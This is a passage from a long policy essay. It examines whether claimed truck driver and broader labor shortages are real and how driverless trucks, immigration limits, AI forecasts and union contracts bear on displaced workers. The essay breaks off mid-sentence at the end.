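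Workers whose plants moved to Mexico could qualify for the program, but it had never covered job losses caused by machines. Workers whose plants installed robots therefore usually could not qualify. In 2019 Senator Gary Peters of Michigan proposed extending the program to workers displaced by automation, but Congress did not pass the bill.

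## The truck driver shortage and driverless trucks, 2005 to 2026

Truck drivers may be the next large group of workers to lose their jobs to machines, and no federal program exists specifically for workers who do. In the spring of 2025 Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. The industry's main lobby, the American Trucking Associations (ATA), had reported a shortage of drivers since the 1980s, which gave the industry a justification for the new trucks. Over the next year and a half the federal government moved to take most foreign drivers off the road, and the Teamsters union sued California over its rules for driverless trucks.

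### Counting missing drivers

The American Trucking Associations (ATA) calculates the driver shortage by estimating how many drivers the country's freight requires and subtracting the number in the market. In 2005 it announced that long-haul trucking was 20,000 drivers short, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study Shows Industry Short 20,000 Drivers; Trends Point to More Severe Shortage* (2005). Its estimate rose from 61,000 in 2018 to 80,000 in 2021, according to Goodkind's *A shortage of 80,000 truck drivers is wreaking havoc* (2021). ATA also forecast a shortage of 174,000 by 2026, as quoted in Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage* (2019).

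The number of drivers required depends on how much each one hauls. David Correll, a researcher at MIT, told Congress in 2021 that long-haul drivers spent an average of 6.5 hours a day at the wheel, out of the 11 that the law allows, largely because they had to wait at warehouses. Another 18 minutes a day would raise driving time by

18 / 390 ≈ 4.6 percent.

The shortage of 80,000 drivers equaled about 4 percent of the country's two million heavy-truck drivers, so shippers could have closed the gap by loading and unloading trucks a little faster.

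ATA's calculation leaves out pay, as did General Electric's forecast in 1955 and the National Science Foundation's in 1987. Pay can, however, be used to test the result. Between May 2006 and May 2024, the median hourly pay of heavy-truck drivers rose 64 percent, from $16.85 to $27.62, while the median for all American workers rose 63 percent. In a lasting shortage, drivers' pay should have risen noticeably faster than other workers' pay.

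The economists Stephen Burks and Kristen Monaco ran a fuller test on federal data in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?* (2018), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in shorter form in March 2019. They found signs of a tight labor market since 2003, including rising pay before adjusting for inflation. They also found that drivers move into and out of the occupation in response to pay much as other blue-collar workers do. Because new drivers need only a license and a few weeks of training, Burks and Monaco saw no reason to think that higher pay would fail to bring in more drivers, given time.

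The freight boom of 2021 bore this out. Rates rose sharply, and the number of interstate drivers with commercial licenses grew 6 percent in one year, according to *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), a rule from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking safety. There are about 3.8 million such drivers, so the increase was more than 200,000, well over twice the shortage that ATA reported that year.

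Congress had meanwhile ordered a study of drivers' pay from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Their 2024 report concentrated on truckload carriers, which haul full trailers over long distances for hire. According to FreightWaves' *Driver shortage claim ‘spurious,’ fixation on efficiency causes turnover*, the panel called claims of a shortage "spurious." It could not check ATA's figures, because ATA does not publish its techniques and assumptions, and carriers choose whether to answer its survey (FreightWaves quotes the passage). The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, had made the same complaint in Land Line's *ATA’s “Driver Shortage” Refuted By … ATA* (2023), and pointed out that ATA's projections changed with every report.

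ATA disputed the National Academies' conclusion. Its economist, Bob Costello, argues that turnover and the shortage are separate, and that ATA's shortage report measures only the shortage. He does list higher pay among the remedies, along with more time at home and a lower minimum age for interstate driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. His best reply to the pay test is that when carriers raised pay, many drivers chose to drive less. That can happen when people paid by the mile have a target income, and it would reduce the effect of a raise. But the jump in licensed drivers in 2021 suggests that new drivers more than made up for the reduced driving.

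### Turnover in a fleet of 100

ATA's members are not imagining their trouble with hiring. Large truckload carriers had turnover of 81 to 90 percent a year between 2016 and 2020. A fleet with 100 trucks and 90 percent turnover has to hire 90 people a year, but that does not mean that 90 of its 100 drivers leave. Seventy may stay all year while the other 30 seats change hands three times each:

30 × 3 = 90.

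The pattern is realistic because about 30 percent of drivers leave a carrier within three months of joining and only about 40 percent stay a year.

If it takes two weeks to fill each seat, the fleet has

90 × 2 / 52 ≈ 3.5

trucks standing idle at any time. Its recruiters never finish. Yet if all 90 people went to drive for similar fleets nearby, the country has exactly as many drivers as before.

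A lack of licensed drivers, by contrast, would leave trucks idle even if nobody ever quit. If ten such fleets needed 1,000 drivers between them and only 950 people were willing to do the job, 50 trucks would have no driver, and a fleet that treated its drivers better could fill its seats only by taking drivers from the others.

Truckload carriers put up with turnover because preventing it also costs money. One commenter on the federal license rule put the cost of losing a driver at $12,799. At that rate, a carrier with 100 drivers and 90 departures a year would lose about $1.15 million annually. A $5,000 raise for all 100 drivers would cost $500,000 and would pay for itself only if it prevented about 40 of those departures. A manager who doubts the raise would keep that many drivers leaves pay unchanged and continues advertising, much like the employers with wage-setting power who leave vacancies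 open.

Carriers that combine many customers' shipments in one trailer hire people with the same license as other carriers do, but they generally pay better and get drivers home more often. Their turnover has usually been between 10 and 15 percent. According to OOIDA's *The Churn* (2025), the difference goes back to the deregulation of trucking in 1980, after which thousands of non-union carriers entered the business and drivers' bargaining power and real pay declined.

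Drivers and their employers also describe the problem differently. In a 2024 survey by the industry's research institute, carriers ranked the driver shortage third among their concerns, while drivers left it out of their top ten and ranked pay second (Murray, 2025). A year later, the shortage fell out of the combined top ten for the first time in the survey's 21 years, and drivers ranked pay first (Cannon, 2025, *Bye-bye driver shortage*).

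In October 2025, Costello told ATA's annual conference that the country had "a quality problem around drivers, much more so than an absolute number." Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025) attributes this change in message to Sean Duffy, the Secretary of Transportation, who had just moved to push 200,000 foreign drivers out of the industry. Freight had also been in a slump since 2022, and carriers had more trucks than loads. But carriers still ranked the shortage third two years into the slump, so the slump cannot be the whole explanation. An industry that wanted to stay on good terms with the administration had a reason to stop saying it needed every driver it could get.

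### Licenses for foreign drivers

States can give commercial licenses to foreigners who live in the United States without permanent residence, including asylum seekers and refugees. About 200,000 people held these licenses in 2025, roughly 5 percent of interstate drivers. On September 29, 2025, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) limited them to people with visas for seasonal farm workers, other seasonal workers, or investors from certain countries. A federal court suspended the rule in November, but the agency issued a nearly identical final rule in February 2026, which took effect on March 16.

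FMCSA expects only about 6,000 people a year to qualify. The other 194,000 may drive until their licenses expire, so most should leave trucking over about five years. The agency cited safety, saying that states cannot check a foreign applicant's driving record abroad and that it had identified 17 fatal crashes in 2025 caused by drivers who are now ineligible.

Many groups objected that the rule would worsen the shortage. FMCSA answered that there was no shortage, citing idle trucks, bankruptcies and ATA's own retreat from the claim. It expected experienced drivers who had left during the slump to come back, which was a reasonable forecast given the numbers available at the time.

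Its account of what would happen to the foreign drivers was weaker. The agency wrote that most of them would probably have left the industry anyway because turnover is so high. But turnover is mainly drivers moving from one carrier to another, and those drivers still need a license. The agency confused turnover at a company with turnover in the occupation. People make the same mistake when they treat a fleet's 3.5 idle trucks as evidence of a national shortage.

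Drivers' organizations split over the rule. Teamsters California told the agency that the rule threatened the livelihoods of 200,000 people. OOIDA argued that carriers had used false claims of a shortage to exploit cheap labor, and hoped the rule would reduce turnover.

By 2026 drivers were becoming harder to find. FleetOwner's *Driver shortage reemerges as fleets face fewer than 20,000 build slots*, a trade report from May, describes renewed talk of a shortage after several quiet years, although it calls retention the core problem. In September, Benjamin Fong, who writes about the logistics industry, also described drivers becoming scarcer in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (2026). He reported that drivers' pay was rising and that freight rates had climbed because carriers had lost capacity, not because there was more to haul. He blamed the license rule and stricter enforcement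 of an English requirement. Rising pay makes this shortage more convincing than the one ATA had described for twenty years, and the government helped create it.

The rule may not last. In September 2026 judges on the appeals court in Washington questioned whether the department had justified it on safety grounds (Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*). Federal officials have also pressed states to cancel licenses issued under the old rules, and by May states had revoked more than 28,000 in response. On November 13 another appeals court stopped federal officials from withholding $73 million in highway money from New York, which had let licenses outlast drivers' immigration papers. The court reasoned that no regulation had forbidden this at the time (Rahman 2026, *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*).

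### What a driverless truck has to beat

Makers of driverless trucks adopted ATA's figures early. TuSimple and Aurora both cited the driver shortage in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, the year they went public, and industry witnesses repeated the argument at a House hearing on automated trucks in September 2023. Torc's *Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a one-page paper by a subsidiary of the truck maker Daimler, cited ATA's shortage reports of 2019 and 2021 three months before Costello dropped the claim. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the industry was still saying driverless trucks could save lives and help with a driver shortage.

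Aurora's prices depend on the cost of a driver, though, and not on whether a carrier can find one. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports that Aurora wants at least $0.85 a mile from carriers that buy their own trucks and subscribe to its driving system. A human driver's pay and benefits cost carriers about $1.00 a mile in 2024, by the industry's own estimate. A truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would therefore save its owner

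($1.00 − $0.85) × 100,000 = $15,000,

less the cost of the sensors and computers. It could also save more, because a driverless truck does not have to stop after 11 hours. If drivers' pay and benefits rise by 10 percent, the gap widens from 15 cents a mile to 25.

The license rule could speed up automation in this way even if nobody intends it to. Fong writes that a tighter labor market has made driverless trucks more appealing, but that is his own observation. The companies he describes base their case mainly on safety and on economics that they expect to turn in their favor soon. FMCSA counted on human drivers to fill the gap.

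The Transportation Department is nevertheless pursuing both policies. It recently let driverless trucks use warning lights on the cab when they stop on the shoulder, where the old rule required a person to get out and set up reflective triangles. In October 2026 it published a plan for moving automated vehicles from limited to wider use, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). The government's two policies reinforce each other in trucking, unlike in farming, where its cut in the minimum wage for foreign workers discourages the use of machines that it says it wants.

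There are still very few driverless trucks. Aurora's had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026), about as far as four or five long-haul drivers go in a year. The company took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. It plans to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and the carrier Hirschbach intends to add 500 to its fleet in 2027 and 2028. Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to be building 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). The United States has more than two million heavy-truck drivers. These trucks are too few to relieve a shortage on the scale that ATA used to report, and few drivers have yet lost work to them.

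### Vetoes, lawsuits and contracts

The Teamsters have pushed for laws requiring a person in the cab of self-driving trucks. California's Democratic-controlled legislature passed such bills by large majorities in 2023 and 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed both, arguing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to regulate the trucks. In 2025, Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill passed by that state's Democratic-controlled legislature.

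In April 2026 California decided to end its ban on testing heavy driverless trucks. Teamsters California sued the state's motor vehicle department on August 5. Later that month, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that Aurora and Kodiak, another developer, were among the first companies to receive test permits.

News reports of the suit differ on how many jobs the union thinks are at risk. Carscoops gives 200,000 in the headline *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026), and Bonk gives about 400,000 in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026). California has roughly 200,000 drivers of heavy trucks, so even the lower figure would be right only if nearly all of them eventually lost their jobs. The higher one must include people who drive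 smaller vehicles or do other work. In 2018 the sociologist Steve Viscelli made a more careful estimate, that automation threatened about 294,000 long-distance jobs in the whole country. He thought that highway driving was the easiest part to automate and that people would go on driving in cities and at terminals.

Critics of the suit argue that the union prospered in the past by adapting to new technology (R Street Institute, *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it*, 2026). It did, but it had more to bargain with then. Its national contract with UPS requires the company to give notice before it brings in driverless vehicles and to bargain over the effects. But most long-distance truckload drivers have no union, so they cannot negotiate payment for accepting the new machines, the way West Coast dockworkers did in 1960, and can turn only to legislatures and courts.

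Representative Vince Fong of California has proposed a national framework for driverless trucks that would override state laws, and House members have put it into the surface transportation bill now before Congress. If it passes, states could no longer require a human operator.

### Help for displaced drivers

A driver who loses a job to automation can apply to the same underfunded federal program as any other displaced worker. When Newsom vetoed the 2023 bill, he told the state's labor agency to consult the parties and recommend ways to soften the effect on jobs, but this gave drivers no benefit they could claim. Torc's paper mentions training programs that driverless truck companies are creating and refers readers to USAVJobs.com. These programs prepare people for jobs in the new industry, which needs far fewer people per truck, and include no commitment to drivers who are let go.

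The federal government has made one estimate of what drivers lose when they have to leave, and it comes from the license rule. FMCSA listed jobs that a former driver could probably get, mostly driving delivery vans and moving freight by hand. Including benefits, these pay $31.53 an hour, against $39.19 for commercial drivers, a loss of

($39.19 − $31.53) × 2,080 hours ≈ $16,000

a year. The agency did not count this as a cost of the rule, and it offered no help. An American driver replaced by a machine would face much the same choice of jobs.

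For now, enough drivers leave the occupation each year to offset the jobs lost to driverless trucks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 237,600 openings a year for drivers of heavy trucks through 2034, nearly all to replace people who retire or change occupations. If each driverless truck does the work of two drivers, 1,000 new ones a year would remove 2,000 jobs, equal to less than 1 percent of those openings. To remove jobs as fast as drivers leave them, manufacturers would have to build almost 120,000 driverless trucks a year, about half the number of heavy trucks that Americans buy. Long before production reached that level, people without a college degree would find it harder to enter one of the better-paid occupations open to them.

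Attrition would also prevent layoffs at some carriers more than at others. Of the 294,000 jobs that Viscelli thought most at risk, about 211,000 were at truckload carriers, where drivers often leave within months. The other 83,000 were at parcel companies and carriers that combine shipments, where pay is best and many drivers belong to the Teamsters. Drivers there seldom quit, so a company automating its highway routes quickly would have to lay people off.

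## AI presented as the answer to a shrinking workforce, 2023 to 2026

Trucking companies made the shortage argument about one occupation. Since 2023 executives, economists and governments have used it to argue for AI in factories, hospitals and entire economies, usually citing retirements, low birth rates and falling immigration. In 2025 some heads of AI companies predicted the opposite, that AI would soon put huge numbers of office workers out of work. By the summer of 2026 several of them had changed their forecasts, or at least their emphasis.

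### The companies that sell it

Brittany Ng runs the American maritime business of Siemens, a German industrial company that sells software and AI systems to factories and shipyards. On March 3, 2026, she told a Senate subcommittee that American manufacturers had more than 400,000 open jobs because of "a shortage of workers" and increasingly complex production (Ng, *Written Testimony of Ms. Brittany Ng*, 2026). She asked Congress not to slow industrial AI with rules meant for consumer products, and to promote digital tools through federal purchasing, financing and training programs. The National Association of Manufacturers, the industry's main lobby, publicized her testimony in *Siemens on Capitol Hill*.

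The figure of 400,000 openings is plausible but not very large. American manufacturers employ about 12.6 million people, so the openings equal about 3 percent of their jobs. They also hire roughly 300,000 people a month, so an average job stays open for about 40 days, no longer than in the rest of the economy. Some skilled jobs surely take much longer to fill. But most of these vacancies seem to result from high turnover, and manufacturing employment fell in 2025.

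Ng also said that industrial AI was helping manufacturers raise productivity by up to 40 percent. If the whole sector did that and made the same amount of goods, it would need

1 − 1 / 1.40 ≈ 29 percent

fewer workers. That is about 3.6 million people, nine times the number of open jobs. A productivity gain of about 3 percent would be enough to do without the missing workers. Factories with lower costs would sell more, so they would not cut 3.6 million jobs, but a tool as powerful as the one Ng described would do much more than cover vacancies.

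Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that run robots, said at a Las Vegas trade show on January 6, 2026, that the world was short of tens of millions of workers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'*, he wanted "AI immigrants" in factories to do "the type of work that maybe we decided not to do anymore." Growers said much the same about picking tomatoes before 1964, and in both cases whether people will do the work depends partly on what it pays. Huang added that robots would create jobs, as Malay Mail's *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'* (2026) also reported. Human immigrants create jobs by spending their wages, which robots don't have, so any new jobs would have to come from lower prices and higher output.

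### The economists who count workers

In August 2026 Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist of RSM US, argued that retirements and immigration limits would mean "more artificial intelligence, not less." RSM audits mid-sized companies and advises them on technology, including AI. According to HR Dive, the share of Americans aged 55 and over who had a job or wanted one fell from 38.1 to 36.9 percent in a year, and the labor supply shrank by 0.77 percent. Brusuelas estimated that the economy needed only about 35,000 new jobs a month to keep the labor market stable.

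In July 2026 employers cut 23,000 jobs, but the unemployment rate still fell from 4.2 to 4.1 percent. Labor can be scarce without a shortage, as in that month, when there were fewer workers but employers as a group were not trying to hire more.

Gudell (2026), in *Indeed chief economist*, expects the worst labor shortages in health care, construction and the skilled trades, where AI can do little of the work, and notes that hiring has cooled in software and marketing, where AI can do much more. If Gudell is right, AI would do little to relieve the worst shortages. Researchers at the job site Indeed, where Gudell works, project that the American labor force could shrink by nearly 6 million by 2032. Gudell's remedies are apprenticeships, training by employers, and AI tools that match people with jobs, the kind of service Indeed provides. Indeed earns its money from employers looking for staff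 and would benefit if hiring became harder.

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization that opposes most economic regulation, see a "structural shortage of talent" rather than the coming unemployment that others predict. They use this to argue against new policy, warning that headlines about the end of work would justify "hurried, untested policy interventions." Cato also opposes limits on immigration, and Manta (2026) argued in *Americans Won’t Get More Jobs When Immigrants Are Pushed Out* that barriers to skilled immigrants could make the country less competitive. The claim of a talent shortage supports both positions, which Cato already held.

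### AI executives change their forecasts

The best-known forecast of displacement came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had also expected entire categories of jobs to disappear.

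In May 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman admitted he had been "wrong," according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). He later wrote that he was "pretty sure" AI had so far created more jobs than it had removed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief also retreated from a forecast about office work. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos went furthest, saying in June that AI might cause a labor shortage, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Phoenix Technology summarized in Chinese.

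Amodei began to emphasize that companies could use AI to do more with the same staff. But in a June 2026 essay he still wrote that large and lasting job losses were quite possible and might be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking. According to IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), he proposed wage insurance, tax breaks for companies that keep their workers and, if demand for human labor fell permanently, a basic income. His cofounder Chris Olah had warned in May of displacement "at very large scale." Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that AI had not yet materially raised unemployment, which is consistent with Amodei's warning about the next few years.

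Both companies had financial reasons to sound more optimistic about jobs. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions* that each was preparing to sell shares to the public. The economist David Autor told the Journal that executives may have noticed that the labor market was changing more slowly than they had expected, or realized that it is bad business to say your product will wreck the economy. The companies also had a financial reason to issue the earlier warnings, since a product that could replace half of all junior office workers would be worth a great deal. Critics called those warnings "doom marketing," according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). Huang, whose company sells chips to both, called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous."

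Executives in other industries also changed their minds. In a survey by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI to bring large staff cuts fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026. But Meta began laying off 8,000 people that month, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued soon afterward that AI should in theory lead to more jobs. Executives' forecasts, even revised ones, are therefore not good evidence of what employers will do.

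### Immigration limits as a reason to automate

Vice President JD Vance had connected immigration to AI more than a year earlier. Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, told technology founders and investors that cheap labor was "a crutch that inhibits innovation," whether companies found it abroad or through immigration. He argued that firms without it would have to innovate, much as a higher minimum wage leads McDonald's to install more kiosks. Vance, a former venture capitalist, was trying to persuade the audience that the Republican Party's populists and its technology investors wanted the same thing.

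The first half of the argument has some support. Inventors filed more patents for harvesting machines after the bracero program ended, and ageing countries install more robots. Vance's own evidence was weaker. He said productivity had stagnated in nearly every country that imported large amounts of cheap labor, but American output per hour grew by more than 2 percent in 2024, after a record inflow of immigrants.

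Vance also told the audience that technology raises the value of labor and that people worry too much about AI replacing jobs. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that immigration limits push companies toward AI. Daron Acemoglu showed that scarce labor mainly encourages labor-saving technology, so if Vance is right about immigration limits, they will mostly encourage AI that replaces people. After 1964, American farms adopted machines, but farm workers did not get higher wages. Vance's example of cash machines has a similar problem. The number of bank tellers has fallen by more than a third since 2010, although Vance was counting everyone in customer service at financial companies.

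Other officials in the same administration have disagreed about whether there is a shortage at all:

- In September 2025 a White House spokeswoman defended new limits on skilled visas by saying there was "no shortage of American minds and hands," as Axios' *Trump's H-1B change, immigration crackdown could send jobs overseas* (2025) reported.
- Within weeks the Labor Department justified lower pay for foreign farm workers by citing a "persistent and systemic lack" of Americans willing to do the work, according to Fortune (2025).
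- In December President Trump said of the country's plans for its shipyards, "We're going to be employing a lot of artificial things," according to IBTimes UK's *'Need Help From Robots'*.
- In November 2026 the Labor Department proposed ending an exemption for occupations in short supply, including nursing. Hong (2026), in *‘It might be too tough’*, reported that employers would have to advertise such jobs for at least 90 days before sponsoring a foreigner for permanent residence, and could not do so for two years after laying off Americans in similar work.

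Trump made the argument for robots most directly in an interview at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 2026. The interviewer, Tony Dokoupil, mentioned that Ford's chief executive could not fill 5,000 mechanic jobs, and then that a worker at the plant saw robots as a threat. Trump answered, "You can't have it both ways," and predicted that without robots "this country won't have enough people" (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Tony Dokoupil's interview with President Trump here*). But the vacancies were mainly in the repair shops of Ford dealers, where assembly-line robots could not do the work.

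Government policy would cause some of the expected shortage. *Legal Immigration Entry Cuts Hit 2.2 Million* (Xu, 2026), another Cato publication, reported that cuts to legal immigration since January 2025 had kept out 2.2 million people by late November 2026, about a million of them workers. PBS News' *1.2 million immigrants are gone from the U.S. workforce under Trump* (2025) reported a similar loss of workers among immigrants already in the country, based on preliminary survey data for the first seven months of 2025. The PBS figure may be too high, because immigrants who fear deportation are less likely to answer a government survey.

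The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress and takes no position on policy, lowered its projection in February 2026. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s immigration curbs*, reported that it now expected 2.4 million fewer working-age people in 2035 than it had a year earlier, and described AI as an "offsetting factor" that would add 1 percent to output by 2036. The two changes are about the same size. About 200 million Americans are between 20 and 64, so the loss is

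2.4 / 200 = 1.2 percent

of them, and output would fall by roughly that much or a little less. AI could make up for the missing workers in the national total, but probably not on the farms and building sites where many of them would have worked. Bove points out another gap: AI does not pay taxes. The budget office estimated that the immigration measures would add half a trillion dollars to federal deficits by 2035.

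### Too few workers or too few jobs

The economist Dean Baker, a cofounder of the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research, has complained for decades that commentators worry about having too few jobs and too few workers without noticing the contradiction. Baker (2026), in *It's Running Out of Workers Day at the Washington Post!*, responded to a column about a shrinking population by Nicholas Eberstadt of the conservative American Enterprise Institute. Baker argued that the country would not run out of workers if AI took all the jobs, so the two worries cannot both be right. He doubted both, since he saw almost no effect of AI on employment so far.

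Baker is right about the whole economy at any one time, but both fears can still come true in different occupations. In 2025 Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that AI would replace about half of American white-collar workers, according to Wallstreetcn, and he also complained about the shortage of mechanics. Gudell's projection also shows too few nurses and electricians and too many people looking for office work. A laid-off marketing manager cannot become a nurse without years of training and a license, so a country could have high unemployment and unfilled hospital jobs at the same time. Charles Killingsworth made this argument in 1963 and was mostly wrong, because employers trained people once demand was strong. Hospitals have less freedom than factories to do that, because the law requires nurses to be licensed.

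The fears could also come true in different decades, or one could be much larger than the other. Suppose AI left 10 percent of the roughly 170 million people in the American labor force without work, the low end of Amodei's forecast. That would be 17 million people. If 6 million workers then retired or left, as Indeed projects by 2032, and unemployed people took every one of their jobs, the unemployment rate would be

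(17 − 6) / (170 − 6) ≈ 6.7 percent,

well above the present 4 percent or so. At the high end of the forecast it would be about 17 percent. So a shrinking workforce would soften job losses on that scale without preventing them. If the budget office is right and AI adds only 1 percent to output in a decade, the missing workers are the bigger problem. The office itself listed the effect of AI among its main uncertainties.

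### Plans in other countries

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration worried mainly about a shortage of electricians and cooling technicians to build data centers, and said that AI would complement American workers. Several other governments, including Japan's, have cited a shortage of workers as a reason to adopt AI or robots.

In Britain the argument mostly concerns the National Health Service. Its workforce plan of June 2023 projected that without action the service would be short of 260,000 to 360,000 staff by 2036–37. The plan's remedies were more training places and productivity growth of 1.5 to 2 percent a year, partly from AI. The next government went further in its ten-year health plan of July 2025, which said the service would have fewer staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan had projected. It also aimed to bring recruitment from abroad below 10 percent. That month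 the government closed the visa for newly recruited care workers from overseas.

The health service's budget shaped both forecasts. In the summer of 2025, many newly qualified British nurses could not find posts because hospitals lacked the money to hire them, and in August ministers had to promise them help. A health service can have too few nurses for its patients and still turn away nurses who want to work, because the government decides how many to pay for. AI does not itself change that decision, but it could give ministers a reason to pay for fewer nurses.

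Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, reported to the European Commission in September 2024 that the European Union's workforce would be shrinking by nearly 2 million people a year by 2040. If productivity kept growing at its rate since 2015, output would barely hold steady until 2050. Draghi therefore wanted Europe to adopt AI much faster in its main industries. A shrinking workforce makes labor scarcer, which is a sound reason to want higher productivity. But about 13 million people in the EU were unemployed when he wrote, so the forecast did not show that the EU already had a general labor shortage.

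South Korea already has more robots per factory worker than any other country. In January 2024 its industry ministry announced a plan to have a million robots at work by 2030, 700,000 of them in manufacturing, citing the country's shrinking workforce as a main reason. The public and private sectors would invest more than 3 trillion won.

China's ministries forecast in early 2017 that ten priority manufacturing industries would be short of nearly 30 million skilled workers by 2025, and officials and robot companies have repeated the figure since. In August 2025 the official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, not counting students, was 18.9 percent. Both figures can be right, because the forecast was about skilled factory workers and many of the unemployed were graduates who did not want factory jobs. Also in August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for spreading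 AI through the economy and told officials to assess the risks to employment and steer investment toward uses that create jobs. Like the American training law of 1962, the Chinese policy allows for both a shortage of workers and the loss of jobs to automation.

### What unions have bargained for

Susan Helper, an economist who worked on manufacturing policy in the Biden White House, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that robots were unlikely to reduce the number of jobs but could lower their quality. She pointed to Germany, Japan and South Korea, which have many robots as well as high manufacturing employment and wages (Helper 2026, *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology*). All three also export heavily, so other countries may not get the same result. Unions have bargained over both the number of jobs and their quality, and some dispute that workers are scarce.

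Hospitals and technology companies present AI as a way to relieve a nurse shortage. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, says that the country has enough nurses but too few good nursing jobs, and that hospitals want to use AI to justify thin staffing. The union counts more than a million people with active nursing licenses who do not work as nurses, and blames hospitals for assigning too many patients to each nurse. Some of those people have retired or now teach or manage, and would not return on any terms. Median pay for registered nurses rose 28 percent from 2019 to 2024, compared with 24 percent for all workers, which suggests a somewhat tight market and gives the hospitals' claim modest support. A severe shortage should have raised pay much more.

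In January 2026 nearly 15,000 nurses in the union's New York affiliate went on strike against three large hospital systems, mainly over staffing, health benefits and violence by patients. They also wanted limits on AI. The contracts they won in February raised pay by about 12 percent over three years and included safeguards on the use of AI. The nurses did not have to settle whether there was a national shortage. A real shortage would have helped the union's case for controls on AI, because hospitals have to negotiate with striking nurses they cannot easily replace.

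Las Vegas hotel workers bargained on the assumption that machines would take some of their jobs. In contracts reached in late 2023, the Culinary Union won up to six months' notice of new technology that affects jobs, and severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for workers displaced by technology or AI. Nevada had one of the highest unemployment rates in the country at the time, so the casinos could not easily have argued that robots would only fill vacancies.

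The sharpest dispute is at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. The company controls Boston Dynamics, the maker of the humanoid robot Atlas. At the same Las Vegas show where Huang spoke of AI immigrants, Hyundai said it would use Atlas at its plant in Georgia from 2028 and planned to build up to 30,000 robots a year. On January 22, 2026, Hyundai's Korean union announced that no robot would enter the company's workplaces without an agreement between labor and management. The union's contract already requires the company to bring new machines that affect members' jobs before a joint committee.

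The union argued that Hyundai wanted the robots because they would cost less than workers. It calculated that staffing one position around the clock takes three workers, who together cost about 300 million won (some $200,000) a year, while a robot costs only maintenance after purchase. The union left out the purchase price, which could be large, and assumed that the Atlas robot could do a worker's job all day, which Hyundai has yet to show.

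Hyundai is a poor example of a labor shortage. When it hired production workers in 2023 for the first time in ten years, so many people applied for 400 jobs that its recruiting website crashed. Its union has also demanded that the company raise the retirement age from 60 to 64, which would keep thousands of experienced workers in the plants. The Korean employers that do struggle to hire are small factories, farms and shipyard subcontractors, which are also the least able to afford humanoid robots. The government let them bring in up to 165,000 foreign workers in 2024 under its main visa for such jobs.

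Unions have been more willing to accept machines where their members would run them. In 2020 the International Union of Operating Engineers, whose members drive bulldozers and cranes, agreed to work with Built Robotics, a San Francisco company, on training members to operate its self-driving excavators. The company presented its machines as a remedy for a lack of skilled operators. The union trains many of the country's operators, so it could supply people for the new jobs instead of opposing the machines. The arrangement suits its members as long as contractors are short of operators. If one person comes to supervise several excavators and construction slows, the union will need notice and severance terms like those the hotel workers have.

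## Where workers are scarce and where AI replaces them

A union and an employer can bargain over one plant without knowing whether the country is running out of workers, but a government preparing for AI needs to know. If AI reduces the need for workers no faster than people retire, few employees have to lose their jobs. But that requires AI to do the retirees' work, and much of the research from 2026 suggests that it is better at the work of people who are not retiring.

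### How fast the workforce will shrink

Ruggles, who explained why Richard Easterlin's forecast of rising pay for young men failed, projects that in the 2030s more Americans will leave the labor force than join it. CHRO Association's *The US Workforce Is Shrinking. Could AI Be an Effective Antidote?*, an article for human resources executives, gives the totals. The labor force would grow by 9.1 million in the ten years to 2030 and shrink by 2.1 million in the ten years to 2040. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, expects a much faster decline, of 5.9 million workers between 2025 and 2032. As a share of the labor force, Ruggles's decline is

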